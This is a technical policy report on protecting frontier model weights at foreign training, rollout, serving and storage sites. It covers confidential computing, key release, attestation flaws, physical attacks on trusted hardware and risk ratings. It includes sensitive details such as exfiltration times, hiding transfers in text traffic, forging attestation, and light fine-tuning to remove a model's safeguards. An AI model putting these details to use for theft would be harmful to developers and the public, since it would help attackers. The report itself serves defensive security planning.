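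Even a link of 0.84 gigabits per second can move 1 TB in under three hours. Normal training also sends weights over the link. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), the central machine collects pieces of the weights from each site, merges them and sends back updated ones. After a full cycle, every part of the model has crossed the link. A filter that looks for weights in the outgoing data would therefore be useless. Keeping the central machine in the home country doesn't help much, because every training site still needs a full copy.

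Spreading a training run over several countries can reduce the damage from a power cut or missile, because training continues when a whole site drops out, and the site can rejoin later.

Model parallelism would avoid the full copies, because each site holds only some of the parameters and passes intermediate results to the next. A foreign site with a third of the layers would not have a working model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the company Pluralis Research trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way. But the largest models are at least a hundred times bigger, so this is more a research direction than an option for a developer choosing a site in late 2026.

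The SL5 draft says that spreading training across sites "may prove infeasible" under its limits on transfers between enclaves. It suggests one speculative alternative, in which sites do reinforcement learning separately and exchange gradients once a day on encrypted drives.

### Rollouts abroad, trainer at home

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide across sites. Jiang and colleagues report that generating rollouts takes over 70% of the elapsed time. It also suits different hardware from the training step. A developer could keep the trainer at home and generate the rollouts wherever power is available. *ECHO-2* (2026) describes a system that trains centrally and generates rollouts on cheaper machines elsewhere.

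The foreign part looks like a serving site. It has no optimizer state, gradients or training code, and it spends its time producing text. But it also receives the newest weights of an unreleased model throughout the run. Published systems show how widely these weights can travel:

| System | Parameters | Where it generated rollouts | How the weights arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | More than 800 machines worldwide | Full copies |
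| Composer 2 (2026) | 1.04 trillion | The United States and Europe | Compressed changes, a few gigabytes per step |
| AuroraRL (2026) | 4 to 14 billion in tests | Up to four regions on three continents | Only the changed values |

The systems that send only changes to the weights do so to save time. Jiang and colleagues found that a full checkpoint of a one-trillion-parameter model took 87.5 minutes to travel between two Amazon cloud regions. The small transfers can understate exposure to theft, because the receiving cluster may already hold the rest of the model. Cursor's rollout clusters combined each set of changes with the weights they already had, so every cluster always held a complete model. *Train High, Ship Low* (2026) observes that INTELLECT-2 and ECHO-2 change how and when weights arrive, but every rollout worker still gets all of them.

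The developer may not operate the rollout site itself. Cursor ran its rollouts with Fireworks AI, whose development machines criminals accessed in October 2026. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single fleet of machines that handles customer requests, internal use, testing and rollouts. A permit for "inference" at such a site could let in every version of an unreleased model, and an outside inspector may not be able to tell these uses apart. A permit should therefore name both the activity and the model versions allowed on site.

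Rollout sites are easier to restrict than public ones because all their output goes to one known recipient, so the developer can block every other destination. Rollouts can also wait in a queue, because some systems let the model that generates them lag a few updates behind the trainer. But some training methods tolerate little delay, and the output isn't always only text. Cursor's machines, for example, also sent back a record of which parts of the model had handled each token.

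A hostile site could corrupt the training by returning fake or badly chosen rollouts. Systems that use strangers' machines already have safeguards against this. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) assigns questions in a fixed random order so that nobody can pick the easy ones. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a platform called grail, which checks a fingerprint of the model's internal state to confirm that each rollout is genuine. The developer should also score the rollouts at home, because a genuine rollout with a false score would still corrupt the training.

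Losing a rollout site does less damage than losing the trainer. Cursor reports that partial and full outages of its inference and practice environments during the Composer 2 run did not stop the job.

### Can a foreign campus be as safe as one at home?

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quoted two analysts on the security of training models abroad in an article from around the US election of November 2024. Yusuf Mahmood, then a research fellow at RAND, expected it to be "significantly harder" to secure weights at sites abroad. Konstantin Pilz, a semiconductor researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, thought China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained there. One of his reasons was that American intelligence services are less able to investigate and prevent theft in other countries. In the article, neither analyst distinguishes between a site run by the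 developer and one run by a local company.

That distinction is central to the more favorable view. Brookings counts the operator among the deciding factors and argues that none of the risks necessarily rules out foreign hosting. War on the Rocks argues for American-backed sites abroad, provided that the weights can be used only inside secure hardware and that contracts penalize violations. Neither promises that foreign sites would be as secure as domestic ones.

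One can reasonably argue, though, that training abroad is no riskier than training in the United States. The strongest protections have to be built in from the start, and the SL5 draft sets the same requirements for every facility in a developer's network. A new foreign campus built to those requirements, with the developer's own staff and no other tenants, could be safer than an older rented building in the United States. This is especially plausible if the likely thief is a criminal group or a spy agency from a third country.

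The argument is much weaker when the possible thief is the host government. A developer can copy the walls, locks and encryption of a domestic site, but it can't bring its home country's police or courts. The SL5 draft and Brass-Gershovich et al. both suggest that the highest levels of protection may need government help, for example with vetting staff. The developer's home government can offer less of this help abroad, and the host government might object to it.

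A developer should also compare the foreign site with the best one it could build at home in the same time. American projects face growing obstacles but still move faster than those in most other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). If building abroad would save only a few months, a developer could reasonably decide that the time saved isn't worth the added risk to an unreleased model.

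### Ratings for training sites

The ratings below are for a one-trillion-parameter frontier model at a campus the developer runs, with encrypted storage and local technicians. Rollouts have their own column because they expose less know-how than full training.

| | Full training | Rollouts only |
|---|---|---|
| Most complete artifact on site | Finished unreleased model, with code, data and settings | Latest unreleased model |
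| Form, and who holds the keys | Plaintext in chip memory, encrypted on disk; keys in use on site | Same |
| Time on site | Months | Weeks to months |
| Number of copies | At least one live copy, plus many checkpoints | One for each group of machines, possibly dozens |
| People and software with access | Many engineers, technicians, frequently changing code | Fewer engineers, technicians, more stable code |
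| Normal outbound traffic | Mostly logs; about 1.1 gigabits per second with daily network backups | Rollouts and technical records, to one recipient |
| How long it stays valuable | Until rivals match the model; some insights last longer | Until rivals match the model |
| Shortest time to remove a full copy | About 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or one trip with a drive | Same without a cap; about 3 days at 4 megabytes per second |
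| **Theft** | Medium at best; high if local staff can reach plaintext | Medium at best; high if local staff can reach plaintext |
| **Compelled disclosure** | High if anyone in the host country can export the weights; otherwise medium | Same |
| **Sabotage** | High | Medium if the developer checks and scores rollouts at home |
| **Loss of service** | Medium with a recent checkpoint and spare capacity elsewhere; otherwise high | Low if other sites can take over |

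Neither kind of site can be rated low risk for theft, because both training and rollouts need the plaintext weights of a valuable model. Better hardware and stricter access can make those weights harder to steal, but the developer then relies on those controls working for the entire run.

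## Serving finished frontier weights abroad

A serving site must hold the whole finished model in its chips' memory, in usable form, to answer any request. To a thief who wants a working product, the site is therefore about as attractive as a training campus in the last week of a run, and it stays attractive for as long as the developer sells the model. Serving still looks like a safer job to send abroad than training, because the training code, the data and most of the researchers can stay at home.

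Serving models is also a likely use for electricity abroad. Training once dominated spending on AI computing, but Brookings notes that ongoing research and running models now appear to take a growing share.

### How serving multiplies the copies

A serving site divides its chips into groups, each big enough to hold the model. Each group loads its own copy and handles a share of the requests, so the number of copies grows with the number of customers. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 is a rack of 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). Each GPU has 288 GB of memory, according to Hashrate Index, an industry site. The rack's 20.7 TB could hold at most 20 copies of a one-trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter, and fewer in practice because the chips also need memory for the conversations in progress. Even at one copy per rack, a full installation of 1,152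 GPUs (16 racks) would contain 16 copies, and a large campus could have many such installations.

Each extra copy adds machines, drives and repair visits where security could fail. Suppose each of 1,000 groups has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of a serious gap in its defenses. If the gaps were independent, the chance of at least one in a year would be 63%. In practice, gaps tend to occur together, because the same faulty setting often reaches every machine at once.

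If the developer already serves the model from a poorly guarded rented building, adding a well-run campus abroad gives a criminal gang little new opportunity to steal the weights, but it makes the host government a possible thief.

The copies may also be on different makes of chip. The newsletter writer elsiejang1 points out in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA, each with its own security design. The writer also points out that weights are only as secure as the weakest of them. A developer should rate the security of each type of chip at a site separately.

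### Quantized copies

Developers often quantize a model before serving it, rounding each weight so that it takes fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for a 2-byte number. Small blocks of weights share a scaling factor, which fits those 16 values to the block and preserves much of the accuracy. NVIDIA designed Vera Rubin to run models faster in one such 4-bit format, NVFP4. In that format, the one-trillion-parameter model takes slightly more than 0.5 TB, rather than the 2 TB it takes at two bytes per parameter.

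The quantized copy should be protected as carefully as the original. Customers pay for this version, and the developer wouldn't sell it if rounding had ruined the model. The smaller file is also more convenient for a thief, because it runs on fewer chips and takes about half as long to copy out as a 1 TB file. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer takes about 7 minutes. A thief who hid the transfer in 1% of a busy site's text traffic would need about five months, compared with most of a year for the 1 TB file.

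Nobody can recover the original weights from a quantized copy, because rounding destroys information. This makes the copy a worse starting point for long further training, but it is good enough for light fine-tuning with a LoRA add-on, which may be all a thief needs to remove the safeguards. The developer should still keep the full-precision weights at home, since serving doesn't require them.

### What makes a serving site easier to defend

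A serving program only has to load a model and run it. One well-designed loader may work for many models with few changes, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic on protecting models while they run. The developer can inspect such a program thoroughly once, which nobody could do for training code that changes every day.

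It can also remove most of the access routes that engineers normally use. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* describes a serving setup with no remote login and no administrator's command line. Requests arrive only from an approved gateway. Outgoing connections lead only to the service that holds the keys, the store of approved software and NVIDIA's own verification records. The security logs contain nothing that users wrote.

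This strictness slows the developer down. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires someone to record new fingerprints and update the release rules whenever the model or the serving software changes. The delay would be noticeable for a company that adjusts its product several times a week.

Few people at the site need to understand the model. Technicians can replace drives and restart machines without looking at the weights, and the researchers don't have to move to the host country. Serving still exposes some know-how, mainly the techniques for running a finished model cheaply.

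Bulk theft of the weights is also easier to detect at a serving site than at a training site. Weights have to enter a serving site but never have to leave it, whereas a training site may send home backups or updates of similar size. Any large outgoing transfer from a serving site is therefore suspicious, but a thief could still avoid notice by sending the weights out in small pieces over time.

### Confidential serving, step by step

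Encrypting the stored files doesn't protect the model while it runs. In principle, homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with the weights while they stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it isn't mature enough for models of this size. Confidential computing instead has the chips decrypt the weights inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read.

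NVIDIA last updated its reference architecture for this kind of serving in June 2026. NVIDIA wrote it for companies that want to run a developer's secret model on machines they control themselves, which is close to the problem of a foreign host. Combined with the 2025 white paper, it gives the following sequence:

1. At home, the developer encrypts the finished weights and signs the serving software. It records a fingerprint of every approved program and decides which combinations of hardware and software may receive the key.
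2. The encrypted weights travel to the foreign site. The host's machines can store and copy them but can't read them.
3. The host starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, inside the protected environment. The hardware takes fingerprints of what it loads.
4. The virtual machine asks the key service at home for the key. The service replies with a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer. The processors then send back a signed report containing that number, the fingerprints and a temporary public key.
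5. The key service compares the report with the developer's list.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key so that only that virtual machine can open it, and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts to answer requests.

The whole arrangement depends on step 5, attestation. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the service withholds the key if the evidence is stale, the firmware or software is unexpected, or someone has disabled a security feature. A landlord who installs a modified operating system to read the weights should therefore never receive them in readable form.

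The protected boundary has grown with each generation of chips, which matters because a frontier model is too big for one GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* that the older Hopper chips send data to one another unencrypted when several share a protected job. Blackwell chips also encrypt those links. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Blackwell's protection as covering the weights in the main processor, in GPU memory and on the connections between them. Vera Rubin extends this protection across all 72 GPUs in a rack, according to VentureBeat.

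A developer that rents its machines can already find providers with this technology. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists Microsoft Azure, CoreWeave and Nscale among those adopting it. A developer with dedicated machines can also run all the software on them itself, leaving the owner of the hardware with no administrative role. NVIDIA says this arrangement is meant for AI labs, and it requires trusting the developer's own administrators.

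### Where the key service should be

The easiest place to keep the decryption keys is the cloud provider's own key service. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the provider has technical access to that service, and that a thief who took over the developer's administrator account could change one rule and decrypt everything. A foreign host state could order the provider to do the same, so this option defeats much of the purpose of encrypting the weights.

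Running the key service on the developer's own machines removes that weakness but creates engineering problems. The connection has to cross an outside network, and the developer has to build a secure key store and check attestation reports correctly, which is harder than it sounds.

The white paper's remaining option puts the key service inside the protected environment at the serving site, so the key never leaves that environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's 2024 report as effectively requiring this at SL4 and SL5. If the site is abroad, however, nobody at home can then refuse to release the key. Running the key service at home, inside its own protected hardware, might provide most of both benefits.

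The key service should log every key it releases, wherever the service is located. If it releases more keys than the number of machines that legitimately started, that is one of the few signs of theft that the host can't erase, provided the log is kept in the home country. For especially risky models, the white paper suggests keeping the service offline until someone needs a key. This seems practical for a small site but not for a large one, where machines fail and restart every day.

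The developer can also withhold the key later, but this only stops machines from starting and doesn't affect those already running. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the hardware destroys its working keys when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets, so a host that wanted to keep using the model could leave the power on.

To shorten the delay, the developer could write the serving software to stop unless it gets permission from home every few hours. The host couldn't remove that rule without changing the program's fingerprint, and the changed program wouldn't receive a key. However, a cut cable would also shut down the site, even if nothing else was wrong there.

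### What the host can still see and do

Confidential computing leaves the host in control of the machines. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* explains that the host's software can still schedule, route and restart the work without reading the model. The host can also cut the power or block the network, and NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the technology doesn't defend against denial of service. The host can see how much traffic passes, when it peaks and how much electricity the machines use.

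The host can read customers' conversations if their encryption ends at the host's gateway, which then passes readable requests to the model, but not if it ends inside the protected environment. Ending encryption at the gateway is simpler and doesn't expose the weights, so a developer worried only about theft might choose it. At a foreign site, ending it inside the protected environment is much better, because that protects the conversations as well as the weights.

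The host can copy the encrypted weights and hope to decrypt them later. This is a serious threat to diplomatic cables but less of one to model weights, because they lose value quickly. The threat is greater if the key leaks while the model is still competitive.

A more immediate danger is old software. If the developer replaces a serving program after finding a flaw in it, the host could restart the old version and ask for the key. The hardware would correctly identify that version as authentic, so the key service has to remove it from the approved list.

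New software can have flaws too. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the protection in AMD's processors, notes that attestation proves which code the machine loaded, but not that the code is correct. An attacker might use a malformed request to take control of the serving program, where the weights are readable. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend removing every component the program doesn't need. They also want all parties to be able to audit the source code and confirm that it produces the program in use. Sharing the source code conflicts with secrecy if the developer's fastest serving code is itself worth stealing.

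Attestation is also weak evidence of where a machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (July 2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that connects users to protected machines. The researchers found that an attacker could divert a connection from a genuine server to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. So a valid report doesn't prove that the machine on the other end is in the agreed building.

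Finally, the developer has to trust the chipmaker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's system published by IBM Research, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. This weakness exists at every site that uses the same chips, whether foreign or domestic.

### Physical attacks on protected chips

The protections described so far are designed mainly to stop software attacks. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the machine. They showed that someone with inexpensive equipment could extract secret keys from the protected environments of current Intel and AMD processors, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. Some of those keys sign attestation reports, which NVIDIA's GPU protection also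 relies on.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that a different physical attack could interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD platforms and could also forge attestation evidence on Intel platforms.

A forged report is worse than one compromised machine, because the key service at home relies only on the report when deciding whether to release the key. It could send the key to a machine with no protection, and the developer's log would show an ordinary key release.

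The chipmakers replied that attacks of this kind were never within the scope of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the new research doesn't change that position. AMD took the same position, but it has added a start-up check against an earlier class of physical attack. In its August 2025 white paper, NVIDIA promised protection against "basic" physical attacks and excluded sophisticated ones. For its 2026 architecture, it lists physical attack, without qualification, as something the design doesn't protect against. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says a full repair requires changes to the processor hardware, so it will take time.

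For an ordinary cloud customer, the makers' position is reasonable. *TEE Anchor* points out that machines in tightly guarded data centers are harder to attack physically. *AMD SEV-SNP* explains that the customer doesn't have to trust the cloud provider's software, but does have to trust the provider as the machine's physical host. A large American provider has a great deal to lose from tampering with a customer's server.

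At a foreign site, the physical host may be the party the developer fears. A government that controls the building, or can order the landlord to open it, has physical access and plenty of time, and it can blame a server's absence on a failed power supply. Confidential computing therefore protects well against remote hackers, curious administrators and neighboring tenants, but much less well against the host state. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's conditions for SL4 and SL5 include protection against physical attacks. Today's chips don't provide enough of that protection on their own, so the building has to provide the rest.

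The developer can employ its own guards and put the racks in locked cages with alarms that cut the power. The key service can keep a list of the individual chips the developer installed and permanently refuse any that has been out of contact without explanation. These measures make secret tampering harder, but they wouldn't stop a government that openly seized the site. The developer would at least know to send no more models there.

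### RAND's secure inference data center

In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on August 4, 2026, RAND proposes purpose-built facilities for serving trained models at SL5. The design starts with the building and the circuits. RAND says developers could build these facilities now with proven technologies, and recommends starting on detailed designs and prototypes.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so that breaking into one doesn't give access to the others. The parts communicate through data diodes, which physically allow data to flow in only one direction. A simple diode can be an optical cable with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so no software error can make data flow backward.

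A site that answers questions still needs some route out, and a thief could try to send weights through it disguised as answers. RAND therefore wants engineers to formally verify the protocols between the separate parts, which means proving mathematically that the protocols follow their specification. Such proofs are much easier for small, simple components, which is one reason the design includes only the features the site needs.

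*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a talk from March 2026, shows how far such simplification can go. Comer, who works at RAND, and Young started with the losses an owner couldn't accept, rather than a list of known attacks, and removed every unnecessary step and feature. Their AI data center runs fixed software on custom equipment with no networking. It works intermittently, tolerates delays, restricts what anyone may bring in and keeps very few people on site. They concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center has limited benefit.

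RAND accepts that its design's limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for general use. A public chat service has to reply within seconds at any hour. An AI agent may need to browse the web or work inside a customer's systems, and a coding assistant may get several updates a month. Serving customers' own fine-tuned versions would require constantly bringing new files on site. A site with these restrictions could do little of this, although it might process a large batch of documents overnight.

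RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Governments will probably want most of that work inside their own borders, so the best-protected kind of serving site is the least likely to fill a commercial campus abroad. Its jobs can also wait, so it doesn't need to be close to users. A commercial site could still borrow parts of the design, such as receiving new weights through a one-way link so that nothing could leave by the same route.

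### Distillation through the public interface

None of these defenses stops distillation, because a rival can collect the outputs it needs as an ordinary customer. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported.

A developer can defend against distillation by checking users' identities, limiting usage, detecting suspicious patterns of questions and giving shorter accounts of the model's reasoning. It can do all of this wherever the model runs, so distillation is no reason to keep serving at home.

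The exception is a site where encryption ends at the host's gateway, because the host can then read every user's conversations without opening an account. A site producing a million tokens a second sends out about 86 billion tokens a day, far more than a rival could collect unnoticed as a customer. The developer would see no unusual use and have no account to ban. Ending the encryption inside the protected environment prevents this, unless someone breaks the hardware's protections.

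Serving an unreleased model abroad deserves a stricter rating than serving a public one, because outsiders can't distill a model that only the developer's staff use.

### Ratings for serving sites

These ratings assume a one-trillion-parameter model in a 4-bit format, on a campus that the developer runs with local technicians. Confidential computing removes the easiest routes to theft, such as an administrator copying the weights from memory, and leaves local staff with no key to hand over if an official orders them to. The risk of theft still isn't rated low, because the host could attack the hardware.

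| | Ordinary serving | Confidential serving, key service at home |
|---|---|---|
| Most complete artifact on site | Finished model, quantized | Same |
| Form, and who holds the keys | Plaintext in chip memory, encrypted on disk; keys in use on site | Plaintext only inside the protected boundary; the developer releases keys from home |
| Time on site | As long as the developer sells the model | Same, but the developer can refuse keys for new starts |
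| Number of copies | One for each group of chips, possibly hundreds | Same |
| People and software with access | Operators, technicians, stable code | Technicians can reach the machines; administrators can't read the memory |
| Normal outbound traffic | Text to the public, about 4 megabytes per second at a million tokens a second | Same, plus small messages to the key service |
| How long it stays valuable | Until rivals match the model, which they can begin to do once it is public | Same |
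| Shortest time to remove a full copy | About 7 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, or one trip with a drive; about a day and a half at 4 megabytes per second | Same, after breaking the protection |
| **Theft** | Medium at best; high if local staff can reach plaintext | Medium |
| **Compelled disclosure** | High if anyone in the host country can export the weights; otherwise medium | Medium |
| **Sabotage** | Low if the developer checks outputs against a copy at home; otherwise medium | Same |
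| **Loss of service** | Low if other sites have spare capacity; otherwise high | Same, with the added risk of losing contact with the key service |

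## Sites that hold only encrypted or non-frontier artifacts

A confidential serving site still gets a medium rating for theft because the weights have to become readable somewhere in the building. A developer can get a lower rating by never decrypting the weights abroad, or by sending only models whose theft would do little harm. Encrypted storage protects a valuable file and uses almost no electricity. Running an older model can use as much electricity as running a new one, but it leaves the file readable, so it is safe only if the model is worth little.

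### How encrypted storage works

The developer should encrypt a file in its home country before sending it abroad for storage. It generates a random key, typically 256 bits long, and encrypts the file with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The developer then encrypts that key with a master key that never leaves a tamper-resistant device. The developer can later replace the master key without uploading a 12 TB checkpoint again.

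Cloud storage services often keep a file's key, encrypted with a second key, next to the file, which makes the file quicker to open. A foreign backup site doesn't need to open the file, so the developer should keep both keys at home and give the host only the encrypted file.

A host can still destroy the encrypted file, but it can't easily replace it with a poisoned one. Modern encryption adds a tag that makes decryption fail if anyone has changed even one bit. The developer should also keep a fingerprint of each file at home, so that nobody can pass off an older backup as the latest. The developer can also occasionally download random pieces and compare them with its records, which requires no key.

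The host also learns each file's size and when it arrived, which hint at the number of parameters and when a training run ended. Padding the files and uploading them on a fixed schedule hides most of this.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* keeps other protections in place even when data is encrypted. The US government rules it adapts require protected cables only for unencrypted traffic leaving a secure area, but the draft standard requires them for all traffic leaving a weight enclave. It also calls for two encryption devices in series on links between facilities, from different suppliers in case one device has a flaw. A developer could protect stored weights the same way by encrypting them twice, with separately written software and separate keys.

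### Keeping, splitting and destroying the keys

Even if the local staff can't hand over a key when ordered to, the host government could pressure the parent company, for example by threatening its other business or detaining an employee. Splitting the key among several people makes it harder for one frightened or bribed person to surrender it.

The usual method is secret sharing. Suppose the key is a number *k*. The developer picks a random number *r* and gives three people the shares *k* + *r*, *k* + 2*r* and *k* + 3*r*, with the arithmetic wrapping around at a large prime number. Any two of them can recover *k*. Twice the first share minus the second, for example, is *k*. One share alone fits every possible key equally well, so it reveals nothing about *k*. Two shares might stay at separate sites in the home country and the third in a trusted country other than the host state. The developer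 could then lose one share without losing the backup. The machine that combines the shares briefly holds the whole key, so it also needs to be in the home country.

Access logs are of limited use for detecting copying, because the host runs the storage machines and can copy a drive without leaving a log entry. The developer can rely only on its own record of when the keys were used, which shows whether anyone opened a file through its system but not whether anyone copied one.

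A developer can't prove that a host has erased every copy of the encrypted weights, but destroying the key makes all the copies useless, including any the developer doesn't know about. This works only if the developer destroys every copy of the key, including the backups that a careful company will have made.

### Whether someone could decrypt the file later

A host could copy an encrypted file now and decrypt it later. This risk became more pressing in December 2026, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that adversaries already collect encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. Anthropic and seven other companies supported the move in their *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum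 cryptography* (2026).

Unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warning, according to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat, but researchers expect attacks to improve. Otto treats the ability to change algorithms quickly as the real measure of readiness. That ability helps protect future files, but not copies that a host has already made.

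Cloudflare's chief executive, whom Tsai also quotes, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. Those are public-key methods, which computers use to exchange keys over a network. Large files such as model weights are encrypted with a symmetric cipher such as AES, and the best general quantum attack known against AES would only reduce a 256-bit key to roughly the strength of a 128-bit one.

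The weak point for encrypted weights is probably the delivery of the key. If a key service at home uses RSA to send a file key abroad, the host can record the exchange and keep the encrypted weights. Once someone breaks RSA, the host can recover the key and decrypt the weights. A site that only stores files never receives a key, so its host has no exchange to record. The developer loses that advantage if it stores an RSA-encrypted copy of the key beside the file.

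*AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers from Anthropic. One presents new ways for a quantum computer to attack ML-KEM, the standard meant to replace older key exchanges, but the attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. The other three support the security of the family of methods ML-KEM belongs to.

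Martin notes that some data collected today could still do damage if someone decrypted it a decade from now. Few model weights could do the same. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best openly downloadable model was only 93 days behind the best proprietary one on December 3, 2026. Weights could still do damage if the model has a rare dangerous ability, and so could private data archived with them. Customer conversations can stay sensitive for a lifetime, so they shouldn't go in the same archive.

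### How little electricity storage uses

A large hard drive holds more than 20 TB and draws about 10 watts. Storing three copies of 1,000 checkpoints, at 12 TB per checkpoint, would take about 1,800 drives, which would draw 18 kilowatts. Servers and cooling might bring the total to nearly 40 kilowatts, about one five-thousandth of the 200 megawatts in the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. A single rack of current AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts.

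Storage abroad is therefore insurance, and it gives the developer almost none of the electricity it sought there. A stored copy also lets the developer start a model at the site quickly, but this matters mainly when the connection is slow or broken, since a fast one could deliver the file in minutes.

Once a site computes on the weights, it becomes a serving or training site and needs that rating, even if it only decrypts the model for an hour during a restart drill. A developer that plans to activate a backup site in an emergency should rate it as a serving site in advance, because there won't be time to build cages and vet technicians during the emergency.

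### Less valuable work that does use power

The table gives rough estimates based on the hardware each job needs.

| Work | Electricity it could use | What a thief could take |
|---|---|---|
| Serving older models | High while customers remain | A model that free ones may have overtaken |
| Serving small models | High, because they handle many requests | Possibly much of a larger model's ability |
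| Serving open-weight models | High | No secret weights, but customers' data |
| Cleaning and sorting data | Low to moderate; high if AI models do the sorting | The data and how the developer selects it |
| Simulations and test environments | Moderate; high for detailed physics or video | Tasks, scoring programs and the commands a model sends |
| Experiments on small models | High | Training methods |

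Demand for older models is limited. Customers tend to move to newer ones, and once a better model is free to download, an older one has to compete with it. Some customers will stay because they built products around the old model or need cheap bulk work such as labeling documents. Serving them may fill part of a campus, but it may not fill a large one.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, already run on a large scale in other companies' data centers. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick et al., 2026) reports that at least 16 providers based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model. Hosting open models suits a cloud company better than a developer that sells only its own models. Such a developer could use open models internally, for instance to filter training data, but this frees capacity at home only if they take over work its own models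 were doing there. Licenses can also restrict hosting. For example, a company with more than $20 million in annual sales has to negotiate with Moonshot to serve its Kimi K3 model.

Test environments don't need to hold the weights. A model at home can send commands to a simulated office or a coding task abroad and get the results back. The host could still collect the model's outputs for distillation, so the developer should send only the commands, not the model's reasoning, and keep the scoring at home.

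Small experiments are the easiest item in the table to misjudge. The weights of a tiny test model are worth little, but the code that trained it may contain the methods for the next frontier model. Approving a site based only on the weights it holds would expose those methods to theft.

### A test for "non-frontier"

RAND decides whether a model is frontier by comparing it with the best models of its own time. This works for deciding which new models to protect, but it means that a frontier model stays frontier forever. A developer choosing a site needs to know what a thief would gain from the model today. A model should count as non-frontier only if it passes all four of the following checks.

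**Capability.** The model should be clearly weaker than the best downloadable model on the tasks a thief would want it for. Both models should be compared without their safeguards, since a thief would remove them. The result can depend on the choice of tests. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index in October, proprietary models' lead over open-weight ones grew from 3 points to 12, with Claude Opus 5.5 scoring 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scoring 46. Most of the revised index uses private questions or answers, which developers can't easily train on. A developer should include such tests and require a comfortable margin, because a near tie might reverse on the next set of questions.

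**Time since release.** Raschka looked at the day each major open-weight model came out and counted back to the first public proprietary model with an equal or higher score. The results show how long a lead lasts:

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

A minimum wait of six months would cover all five and give outsiders time to discover what the model can do. The wait has to start at public release, because the developer may have had the model for months before that. A thief who took the weights three months before release might have six months of exclusive use instead of three.

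In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Bresnick and co-authors think this could help American developers widen their lead. If it does, proprietary weights will keep their value longer, and a fixed six-month wait will be too short.

A model can be mediocre overall and still be unusually good at something dangerous, such as finding flaws in software or helping someone make a biological weapon. RAND gives a risk to public safety as one reason to treat a model's weights as critical, and that risk remains after better models come out. The developer should test dangerous abilities separately from overall performance. If a model can do something dangerous that no open-weight model can, it doesn't count as non-frontier, however old it is.

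An older model's weights may help a thief copy or attack its successor. Developers sometimes make a new model by giving an old base model more post-training. A thief with the older version would then have most of the work behind the newer one, and might need only a small update file to rebuild it. Even when the base is new, the old weights may reveal an architecture that the developer still uses. They also let an attacker practice bypassing the safeguards in private, and methods that work on one model often work on related models. A developer can determine from its own records what an old model reveals about its successor, but an outside inspector would have to ask for those records.

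### Why training compute is a poor test

A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold regulators have used, can still be among the best in the world. The number of calculations used in training is therefore not a reliable test of whether a model is frontier, though it looks simpler because it is one number, fixed when training ends.

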